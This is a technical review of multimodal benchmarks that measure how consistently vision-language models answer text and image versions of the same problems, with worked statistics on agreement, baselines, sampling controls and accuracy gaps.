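On SOEBENCH, the set of 150 equation puzzles in REST, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.0% with text, 48.7% with images and 46.0% with a mixture of the two. Despite these similar accuracies, the model often solved a puzzle in one format but not in another. It solved 71.3% of the puzzles in at least one version and only 24.7% in all three.

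The *agreement rate* is the share of problems on which a model gives the same answer in two representations, whether right or wrong. In the invented table, the model's answers match on the 110 problems it solved in both representations and differ on the 66 it solved in only one. On the 24 it solved in neither, it may have given the same wrong answer or two different ones. The agreement rate is therefore between 55% and 67%, and the evaluator needs the answers themselves to calculate it exactly.

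A high agreement rate can include many questions that a model gets wrong in both formats. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, models on average gave matching answers to the text and image versions of 62.53% of the questions but answered both versions correctly for only 42.19%, so about a third of the matching answers were wrong.

On the same benchmark, GPT-4o's moderate agreement between formats comes almost entirely from an accuracy gap. It scored 63.36% with text and 92.01% with images, and its answers matched on 66.29% of the questions. It answered 60.83% of the questions correctly in both formats, which is 96% of those it got right with text. Most of the disagreement came from questions it got right only with images.

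### The three measures in REST

REST has three versions of each question, so van Sprang and colleagues extend the comparison from two answers to three:

- The *render-equivalence rate*, or consistency, is the share of all questions that get the same answer in every version.
- The *cross-modality failure rate* is the share of questions solved in some versions but not all, out of those solved in at least one.
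- *Max modal coverage* is the share of all questions solved in at least one version.

Multiplying coverage by one minus the failure rate gives the share of questions solved in every version. For GPT-5-mini on MMLU, this is 93.4% × (1 − 0.133) = 81.0%. Its consistency was 85.8%, so it must have given the same wrong answer in all three versions of about 5% of the questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never did this on SOEBENCH, where the answer can be any number, so there are many more ways to be wrong.

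On questions that each model had transcribed correctly, average consistency across REST's four question sets ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. These two models also had the highest and lowest failure rates, 98.0% and 8.7%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Qwen2.5-VL scored 84.7% with 32 billion parameters and 83.7% with 72 billion, while InternVL3 rose only from 78.4% with 14 billion to 80.8% with 78 billion.

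Van Sprang and colleagues interpret coverage as what a model could achieve if every question came in the format that suited it. Phi-4 solved 85.9% of the arithmetic word problems in at least one version but only 36.7% in all three, which leaves much room for improvement. However, nobody knows in advance which format will suit a question, and lucky guesses also raise coverage. Independent random guesses on three versions of a four-option question would include at least one right answer 57.8% of the time and would all match 6.25% of the time.

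DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had 68.7% coverage on MMLU, although its accuracy was below 30% in every version. Its consistency there was 2.3%, so its answers agreed across versions much less often than the 6.25% expected from guessing. This could happen if the model favoured a different letter in each version, and counting how often it gave each letter would show whether it did.

Consistency also falls as the number of versions grows. If a model gives its usual answer 97% of the time in each version, independently, and its unusual answers never match each other, its answers will all match about 91% of the time across three versions but only about 72% of the time across the 11 versions in REST+. A lower score on REST+ than on REST therefore does not by itself show that changes of font or resolution are especially disruptive.

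### SEAM's results

SEAM compares two versions of a problem at a time, and Tang and colleagues report accuracy and agreement for 21 models. GPT-5's accuracy was 80.4% with text and 63.2% with images, and it gave the same answer to both versions for 62.7% of the questions. Agreement ranged from 28.7% for Llama-3.2-11B to 63.0% for GPT-5-mini.

Eighteen of the models scored higher with text, and the three exceptions were all small. The largest gap was 26.3 points, for Claude 4 Sonnet. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's gap was only 0.9 points, with an unpaired standard error of about 1.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Tang and colleagues nevertheless write that every model shows a significant gap.

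The averages conceal large differences between subjects:

| Subject | GPT-5, text / image | Gap (points) | Claude 4.1 Opus, text / image | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.710 / 0.746 | −3.6 | 0.806 / 0.718 | 8.8 |
| Chemistry | 0.910 / 0.758 | 15.2 | 0.945 / 0.851 | 9.4 |
| Music | 0.806 / 0.343 | 46.3 | 0.581 / 0.348 | 23.3 |
| Graphs | 0.791 / 0.684 | 10.7 | 0.974 / 0.394 | 58.0 |

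GPT-5 lost most of its points on sheet music and Claude on graph drawings, so a single average describes neither model well. The average would also change if the benchmark contained more chess and less music.

In chess, GPT-5 did better with the board than with the FEN string. At least 12 of the 21 models did the same, although none of the five Claude models did. GPT-5 got about 29 more of the 800 questions right with the board. By McNemar's test, that difference is significant only if GPT-5 got fewer than about 205 questions right in only one format. If its answers in the two formats were independent, there would be about 317 such questions. We therefore can't tell from the published accuracies whether GPT-5 really does better with chess boards, but we could tell from its individual answers.

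### How much agreement to expect

Two accurate sets of answers must often agree, because each question has only one right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate how often two formats with the same accuracy p would agree if they had nothing else in common. Both answers are right with probability p². On a four-option question, each wrong option has probability (1 − p)/3, so the answers match on a particular wrong option with probability ((1 − p)/3)². Adding the three wrong options gives

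p² + 3 × ((1 − p)/3)² = p² + (1 − p)²/3

This is 25% for a pure guesser and 100% for a perfect model. If the accuracies differ, say p with text and q with images, the same argument gives

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3

For GPT-5, this is 0.804 × 0.632 + 0.196 × 0.368/3 = 0.532.

As in the comparison of fonts, an accuracy gap also limits how high agreement can go. At least 17.2% of GPT-5's answers must differ between formats, so its agreement could be at most 1 − 0.172 = 0.828. The observed 0.627 is about a third of the way from 0.532 to this maximum. The last column below gives that fraction for five models:

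| Model | Expected if independent | Observed | Maximum | Fraction of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.532 | 0.627 | 0.828 | 32% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.502 | 0.575 | 0.751 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.369 | 0.503 | 0.847 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.339 | 0.447 | 0.928 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.254 | 0.287 | 0.959 | 5% |

Such limits also help in checking published figures. In a supplementary test, van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions shown as photographs, drawings and text. GPT-5-mini scored 61.5% on photographs, 94.0% on drawings and 96.4% on text, with a consistency of 77.5%. Three answers to a yes-or-no question match only if all are right or all are wrong. With these accuracies, all three can be right on at most 61.5% of the questions and wrong on at most 3.6%, so consistency on the same questions cannot exceed 65.1%. The reported consistency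 must therefore have been calculated on a different set of questions from the accuracies, perhaps only those about positions that the model had read correctly.

Tang and colleagues conclude that current models show little alignment between text and images beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They point out that most models are much closer to the random baseline than to perfect agreement, and that agreement may rise with model size just because accuracy does.

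The comparison makes alignment look weaker than it is, partly because a model with an accuracy gap cannot reach perfect agreement. The choice of p, the accuracy used to compute the baseline, also matters. The paper's graph plots agreement against average accuracy, and the average in its results table includes a third kind of prompt that contains both the text and the picture. For Claude 4.1 Opus, that average is 0.740, which gives a baseline of 0.570, almost exactly the observed agreement of 0.575. Using the separate text and image accuracies lowers the baseline to 0.502, clearly below the observed agreement.

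Agreement above the baseline doesn't prove alignment, because some questions are harder than others in any format. If a model answers half of a benchmark's questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, whatever the format, its accuracy is 60%, and the formula predicts 41% agreement. But agreement would be 81% on the easy half and 25% on the hard half, or 53% overall. The extra 12 points come entirely from shared difficulty. A wrong option that is tempting in both formats would raise agreement further.

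Differences between SEAM's four subjects don't explain GPT-5's result. Calculating the baseline separately for each subject and averaging gives 0.533, practically the same as before. Differences between questions within a subject could still matter, and measuring them would require several runs or several models.

Comparing different models gives some idea of how much agreement can arise without shared internal processing. GPT-5 and Claude models agreed with one another on 64% to 75% of text questions, more often than GPT-5's text answers agreed with its image answers. Much of this agreement comes from high accuracy, since GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus would agree on about 68% of the text questions even if their answers were independent. Still, an agreement rate of 63% is not good evidence that a model processes text and images in the same way.

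### Running the same format twice

A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. It normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. If a model picks option A 80% of the time and option B 20% of the time, two runs on the same prompt will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An evaluator who ran each of two formats once would therefore find 32% disagreement even if the format had no effect.

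The control is to run each format twice. For a given problem, let pₐ be the probability that the model gives answer a with text, and qₐ the probability that it gives it with images. Two text runs agree with probability Σpₐ², two image runs with probability Σqₐ², and one run of each with probability Σpₐqₐ. These satisfy

(Σpₐ² + Σqₐ²)/2 − Σpₐqₐ = ½ Σ(pₐ − qₐ)²

The right-hand side is zero if the two formats produce the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The evaluator can therefore average the two repeat-run agreement rates and subtract the agreement between formats. If text runs agree with each other 85% of the time, image runs 75%, and text with image 63%, the format accounts for 17 points of disagreement and sampling for the other 20. (These percentages are invented.)

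Tang and colleagues used each model's default temperature and do not describe a repeat run. Their combined prompt can partly substitute for one because it contains the whole text version. GPT-5's answers to it matched its text answers 87.6% of the time. This is possible only if GPT-5 gives its most common text answer at least 87.6% of the time, averaged across questions, so two text runs should agree on at least 0.876², or 77%, of the questions. Random variation in the text answers is therefore too small to explain why the text and image answers agreed only 62.7% of the time. The image answers may vary more, especially in music, where GPT-5 was not far above chance.

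REST sets the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable token, but GPT-5-mini does not offer this setting. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) also cites several studies in which outputs varied between repeated requests even at a temperature of 0. When the answers do repeat exactly, the control can miss near-ties, in which any trivial change to the prompt would change the model's answer. A second text version with, for instance, an extra line break would help detect these.

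Some studies outside the matched-format benchmarks do report the control. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* tested whether models that choose actions from road images really use the images. The study, published in 2026, gave five models 144 video frames and measured how often each model's decision changed on an identical image:

| Model | Changed on the identical image | Changed when the image was blank |
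|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 60.4% |
| Cosmos3-SR-33B | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.0% | 99.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.2% | 77.1% |

Removing the content of the image changed Kimi K3's decisions no more often than asking again with the same image. Without the first column, Kimi K3 would seem to depend on the image about as much as Cosmos3 does. Stable decisions don't show that a model depends on the image either. MiniCPM never changed its decision on a repeated image, but it also made the same decision 98.6% of the time when the image came from a different scene.

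*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) compared runs on redrawn versions of an image with a control, repeated runs on one fixed image. In all three models, agreement across the redrawn images predicted correctness better than agreement across the repeated runs, with an average advantage of 0.102 (95% confidence interval 0.083 to 0.121).

The control can also remove most of an apparent effect. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) grouped training problems by difficulty, based on how often a language model solved them in 32 attempts. The groups differed between training runs, with a similarity of 0.751 (1 means identical). But two evaluations of the same trained model had a similarity of only 0.798, so resampling alone reproduced about 81% of the difference.

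Extra runs also make the estimate of the accuracy gap more precise. Wang separates the noise in a score into variation from the choice of questions and variation in the model's answers to the same question. In paired comparisons, the second part is usually larger, and averaging over runs reduces it. However, five runs on 200 problems still cover only 200 problems, so counting them as 1,000 independent results would make the standard error too small.

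## What an accuracy gap can show about reasoning ability

Researchers often treat a gap between formats as evidence about reasoning. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Both versions carry enough information to answer the question.
2. Both versions take the same work to solve.
3. The choice of problems and the chance level favour neither version.
4. The model gets equivalent instructions and the same opportunity to reason in both.

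If the four premises hold, the gap is supposed to measure how badly the model handles the weaker format, and the higher score is supposed to measure how well it reasons. Few benchmarks satisfy all four exactly, so interpreting a gap in practice means estimating how much of it each departure from them could explain.

### Testing the premises

*GSM8K-V* (2025) redraws school arithmetic problems as scenes spread over several pictures, with none of the problem stated in the text prompt. Qwen3.5-9B solved 94.2% of the text problems and 27.8% of the picture versions, a gap of 66 points. Missing information could account for part of this gap, because a scene may not show a quantity that the text states. But people solved 91.2% of the picture versions, and they could seldom have guessed a numerical answer. If their answers came from the pictures, at most about 9% of the picture versions lack necessary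 information, so missing information can account for at most about nine of the 66 points. This limit is approximate because people may fill in a missing detail from their experience of similar problems.

**Equal work.** The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A model can receive the grids as pictures or as lists of digits, with one digit for each colour. Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, tested the two stages separately. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved:

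| Model | Rule from digits, applied to digits | Rule from pictures, applied to digits | Rule from pictures, applied to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Pictures helped the models find the rule but made it much harder to apply. Zhang and colleagues explain that cells that touch vertically in a picture may be dozens of tokens apart in a list. But a model looking at a picture of a large grid often confuses a cell with its neighbours. A reader given only a single score for the whole puzzle would see the net loss and could conclude that pictures hinder the model throughout.

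The benefit of pictures is less certain than the harm. The scores are all multiples of a quarter of a point, which implies 400 puzzles, so o4-mini's three-point gain is 12 puzzles. That gain is significant by McNemar's test only if at most 31 puzzles switched between right and wrong. But all three models gained about the same amount, which makes luck less likely.

In *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026), Qwen 3.5 397B solved 38.0% of the SPaRC path puzzles from text and 48.4% from annotated pictures. The three weakest of the seven models scored within a point of their text results, but they solved too few puzzles in either format for a gap to show. The comparison also favours pictures, because the picture score is each model's best result over several kinds of annotation, while the text score comes from a single version. IsoBench gave text the same kind of advantage by using its best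 text format.

**Equal opportunity to reason.** Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles of the same type. They varied how long OpenAI's o3 could reason and whether it could run Python code:

| Setting for o3 | Text (%) | Images (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
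| Low effort | 68.3 | 6.7 | 61.6 |
| Medium effort | 77.1 | 5.6 | 71.5 |
| Low effort, with Python | 67.9 | 18.1 | 49.8 |
| Medium effort, with Python | 75.6 | 29.2 | 46.4 |

More reasoning on its own improved only o3's text scores, and Python improved only its image scores, where it could use computer-vision software to analyse the grid. Each row uses the same reasoning and tool settings for both formats, yet the gap ranges from 46 to 72 points, so anyone reporting it has to state the tool setting. Researchers should switch tools off to measure how well the model reads images unaided, and leave them on to assess it as an agent that writes code. Python helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less, raising their image scores by less than two points.

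Strict marking can also understate a gap. Without Python, Claude scored 60.2% on text inputs under strict marking, and 72.5% when Beger and colleagues also accepted correct grids in the wrong layout. Its score on images stayed at 5.2%, so the gap grew by about 12 percentage points.

### Right answers and right rules

Even if all four premises held, the higher score would measure reasoning only if right answers came from the kind of reasoning the benchmark is supposed to test. Beger and colleagues checked this by asking for the rule along with the finished grid. They classed a rule as *intended* if it used the concept behind the puzzle, *unintended* if it fit the examples by some other pattern, and *incorrect* if it did not fit the examples.

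In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was instead to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples but produced the wrong grid for the test, and the colour numbers it uses are arbitrary labels.

With text and Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people got right with pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 7% of people's. The researchers could not classify the rules behind 19% of people's correct grids. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%, which narrows the gap slightly.

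The published percentages also show how often each model stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. All the results below are for medium effort with Python:

| Model | Correct grid, text / images (%) | Gap (points) | Intended rule, text / images (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 / 29.2 | 46.4 | 57.3 / 40.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 / 5.8 | 54.6 | 46.0 / 23.5 | 22.5 |
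| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 / 6.9 | 48.1 | 57.5 / 14.4 | 43.1 |

For o3 and Gemini, accuracy overstates how often the model found the intended rule in text and understates it in images. The gap between text and images is less than half as large for rules as for accuracy. Claude stated the intended rule in text about as often as it produced a correct grid, and with images its rate of stating the rule fell almost as much as its accuracy, so its trouble with images evidently began before it had to apply a rule.

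Accuracy on text inputs can overstate ability because the digits that represent colours offer shortcuts that the colours themselves do not. In one puzzle about objects above and below each other, o3 based its rule on which colour had the highest number. That rule happened to work in the examples, although the colours have no order.

With images, a model can find the right rule and still fail, because every cell of the grid must be correct. If each cell has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, only 37% of 100-cell grids would be fully correct. The image version also adds a step, because the input shows colours but the answer must be in digits. Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or a misplaced object, in 49% of o3's image responses and 77% of Gemini's.

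The amount of output seems to matter too. When given images, o3 solved 53.3% of the counting puzzles, which often have small answers, but only 23.3% of the pattern-cleaning puzzles, which require copying most of the grid. People solved more of the cleaning puzzles (89%) than the counting puzzles (61%).

A model that uses an unintended rule may still be reasoning well. For a puzzle about extracting a repeated pattern, o3 devised a five-step procedure that found the shortest repeating unit in each direction. Devising this procedure takes considerable reasoning but doesn't require the concept the puzzle was designed to test.

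It is also unclear how far the digits are responsible for these shortcuts. Nobody tested people on the digit version, so they might have used the same shortcuts. When o3 produced correct grids, its rules were unintended or incorrect about as often with images (30%) as with text (27%), although it may have used Python to turn the images into numbers first. Randomly renumbering the colours for each run would test the digits' effect directly, because a rule based on the intended concept would still hold.

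Classifying the rules involves judgement. Four annotators who independently labelled 192 rules agreed 84.8% of the time on average (kappa 0.70). The stated rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases examined, so they are reasonable evidence, but not proof, of how the models solved the puzzles.

### Whether models reason mainly in text

*CrossMath* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) poses the same mathematics problems as text, as images, and as both together. Its evaluation code for Qwen3.5-9B generates four answers to each problem, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The images come in four styles, which differ in borders, background, font and colour. This design guards against chance variation, cut-off answers, and dependence on one image style. According to Singh and colleagues, the Qwen models in the study did better with text alone than with images alone or with both together.

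Xu and colleagues conclude that there is a reasoning gap between text and vision. A stronger claim is that vision-language models reason mainly in text. The scores alone can't establish either claim, because the models may have misread the images. *CrossWordBench* (2025) found that models that read crossword grids better also solved more of the puzzles, and suggests that visual processing limits their reasoning. But this is only a correlation, and stronger models may be better at both. A transcription test on CrossMath would show how much of the gap comes from misreading the images.

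The code can also load adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. If fine-tuning raised the image score while the text score stayed about the same, as it did for Sun and colleagues, that would suggest the gap came mainly from too little training on image inputs.

There is better evidence that models learn reasoning skills from text and apply them to images. *X-Reasoner* (2025) describes a model that was trained to reason on text alone and then did better than its baseline, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on tasks with images. It kept its advantage after the researchers removed the questions that either model could answer without the image, so the text training had improved how the model used visual information. This suggests that the model uses some of the same reasoning ability for both formats, though that ability need not operate in words.

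*When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) measures how much of an image token's vector inside a model can be expressed as a combination of the vectors of the prompt's text tokens. The share rises steadily through the layers and reaches about 0.21 in the last one on a test called POPE, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. About four-fifths of the image vectors still cannot be expressed this way. The text tokens also absorb visual information across the layers, so the overlap may grow partly because the text vectors become more visual, and it does not show that the model converts the picture into words.

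The evidence shows only that text was the more reliable input for the CrossMath problems and models. Text is not always better. Two models did better with the drawings that Singh and colleagues used than with the equivalent code, and pictures helped with finding the rule in ARC.

### Giving both versions at once

CrossMath's combined version gives the model each problem as both text and a picture that repeats the same information. If the model scores higher with both than with either alone, having both has helped. If it scores the same as with text alone, it may have ignored the picture or read it and learned nothing new. If it scores lower than with text alone, the picture has interfered.

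Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compose and Fuse*, studied this with simple logic problems. A typical problem gives a fact, such as "Bob is curious", and a written rule that curious people are purple, then asks a question with four options. The fact can appear as a sentence, a diagram or a recording of speech. Four open models with between 5.6 and 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 problems in each condition, and their scores work out as follows:

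| Model | Sentence (%) | Diagram (%) | Speech (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.0 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 98.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 95.0 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 94.8 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 95.9 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 84.8 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 96.6 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 84.1 |

Every model scored higher when given the fact in all three forms than when given only the diagram or only the speech. However, the average score fell from 96.4% with the sentence alone to 90.7% with all three forms.

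The lack of a gain over text means little, because the text scores left room for only two to five points of improvement. The losses are more informative, because a model that relied on its best source would have kept its text score. Baichuan and Phi-4 each lost more than 11 points when they received extra copies of a fact they could already use. The other two models barely changed, so redundancy does not harm every model.

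The models seem to have trouble combining the inputs. Wang and colleagues found that performance recovered when they had the models identify the facts first and then reason from them in a separate step. Making the models spread their attention more evenly in the early layers also helped. When each input instead gave a different fact that was enough to answer the question, the average rose to 98.7%, 1.7 points above text alone. Extra inputs were more useful when they gave another way to reach the answer than when they repeated the same one.

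In the redundancy test on IsoBench, adding the image to the text again brought little or no gain. This fits the mixed results of IsoCombination, in which GPT-4 Turbo improved on one graph task and did worse on another.

In CrossMath, then, the lower score with both versions is evidence of interference, not of an inability to reason from images. Adding a blank or unrelated image to the text would help locate the cause. In TokenSwap, Hua and colleagues found that blank images changed accuracy by at most one point, so the mere presence of an image probably doesn't cause much interference.

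### How large the gaps are now

Recent gaps range from almost nothing to more than 60 points, depending on the model and on what the image contains. The last row is negative because the model did better with images:

| What the image contains | Test | Model | Text (%) | Images (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered text | VISTA-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| Rendered text | VISTA-Bench | Qwen3.5-122B | 79.6 | 75.5 | 4.1 |
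| Rendered text | VISTA-Bench | GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| Scenes | GSM8K-V | Qwen3.5-9B | 94.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 |
| Annotated path puzzles | SPaRC | Qwen 3.5 397B | 38.0 | 48.4 | −10.4 |

This table's scores for closed models date from early 2026. Newer models have since replaced those models, so the scores may overstate the accuracy gaps of current systems.

The best models have nearly closed the gap on rendered text. Gemini's gap is 1.6 points, with an unpaired standard error of about 1.4 points on 1,500 questions, so its true gap may be zero. Larger models do not always have smaller gaps. Liu and colleagues measured a gap of 13.7 points for InternVL3.5-241B and 0.3 points for MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which has about 7 billion parameters.

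GPT-5.2's result is surprising because its text score is also low, below that of InternVL3.5-241B. This may be because its settings allowed little reasoning before each answer. Running it again with more reasoning would show whether the 11.7-point gap is typical of the model or of those settings.

Liu and colleagues also converted the images back into text with separate OCR software and gave that text to two smaller models. The best software reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's gap from 6.8 points to 3.1 and InternVL3.5-8B's from 9.1 to 2.4. The remaining gap must come from differences between the original text and the OCR output, such as misread symbols or lost layout, because the models received the question as ordinary text tokens in both conditions. Liu and colleagues instead interpret it as evidence of a deeper difference between text and images.

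Mathematical notation is harder to read than prose because one misread exponent can change the answer. *VisTIRA* (Khaki, Singh et al., 2026) rendered about 5,000 problems as images from NuminaMath, a public collection that ranges from standard exercises to olympiad questions. GPT-5 scored 79.9% with text and 73.9% with images, while the gaps for Qwen3-VL models were only one or two points. The researchers conclude that larger models have smaller gaps, but GPT-5 is probably much larger than some of the Qwen models and still had the wider gap. A language model wrote the LaTeX code for each image, so any mistake it made would affect only the image version.

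Khaki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on solutions that alternate between explanation and Python code. Its score on the rendered problems rose from 58.8% to 61.0%, while training on ordinary worked solutions gave 58.1%. On real homework photographs, the score rose more, from 32.5% to 38.0%. But the photographs came without an answer key, and the researchers kept only those on which two GPT-4o solutions agreed. GPT-4o also wrote the training solutions, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer as GPT-4o does, including when it is wrong.

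The gap is often much larger when the image uses a distinct notation. GPT-5 lost 6 points on the rendered mathematics but 17.2 points on SEAM. The two tests contain different problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by using images for both versions. Models transcribed 15 grids of 225 cells without using code, and the filled cells appeared either as text symbols or as plain squares. Claude Opus 4.6 found 83% of the filled cells when they were symbols and far fewer when they were squares, whether or not the grid had lines. The modality and layout were the same, so the difficulty must come from the marks. A model that reads printed words almost perfectly may therefore struggle with a simple diagram.

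*Seeing Is Not Checking* reports a similar pattern. Text had a significant advantage over images for nine of the ten models on everyday scenes, but for only five on rendered mathematics and five on charts.

### What a gap of zero would show

A model can have no accuracy gap between formats and still reason better in one than in the other. A task that is too easy or too hard can hide the difference, and differences on separate types of question can cancel out. For example, MiMo-VL-7B-RL's overall gap of 0.3 points on VISTA-Bench combines a three-point loss on reasoning questions with small gains on perception questions and on knowledge questions that come with a picture. Each group has only a few hundred questions, so these differences may be due to chance, but the small overall gap does not rule out real ones.

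A model that shows no gap on one kind of problem can still show one on another. On knowledge questions without a picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about the same with text rendered as an image (62.4%) as with ordinary text (62.0%). On knowledge questions with a picture, rendering the text lowered its score from 37.5% to 27.0%.

A low text score can also produce a small gap. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that vision-language models can be poorly calibrated when they receive only text, meaning their confidence does not match their accuracy. It attributes this to training the models on images and text together but then using them with text alone. The text version is therefore not a neutral measure of what the model knows. An evaluator could check the text score by giving the same questions to the language model that the vision-language model was built from.

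Sometimes a model does not need the image to solve a problem. *MathSight* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents university-level mathematics problems with an original figure, a hand-drawn one, a photograph of one, or no image. Qwen3-VL did better without an image than with any of the three kinds of image. If a problem can be solved from its wording alone, similar scores with and without the figure show only that the model did not need the figure.

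Even if none of these explanations applies and the model really does solve the same problems equally well from text and images, it may do so by converting each image into an internal description and then reasoning as it would about text. This hardly matters for problems made of rendered words, because the words contain everything the solver needs, but a description of a scatter plot or a map may omit spatial relations or make them hard to recover. Problems with hundreds of plotted points and an obvious overall trend would be a better test of visual reasoning.

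Equal scores can also come from memory. VISTA-Bench takes its questions from public benchmarks, and NuminaMath includes worked solutions. A model that has memorised an answer from text may recall it once it has read the question from an image. Its scores would then match without any reasoning in either format. SOEBENCH reduces this risk by using new problems. Changing the numbers in familiar problems would show whether the model can still solve them when the remembered answer is wrong.
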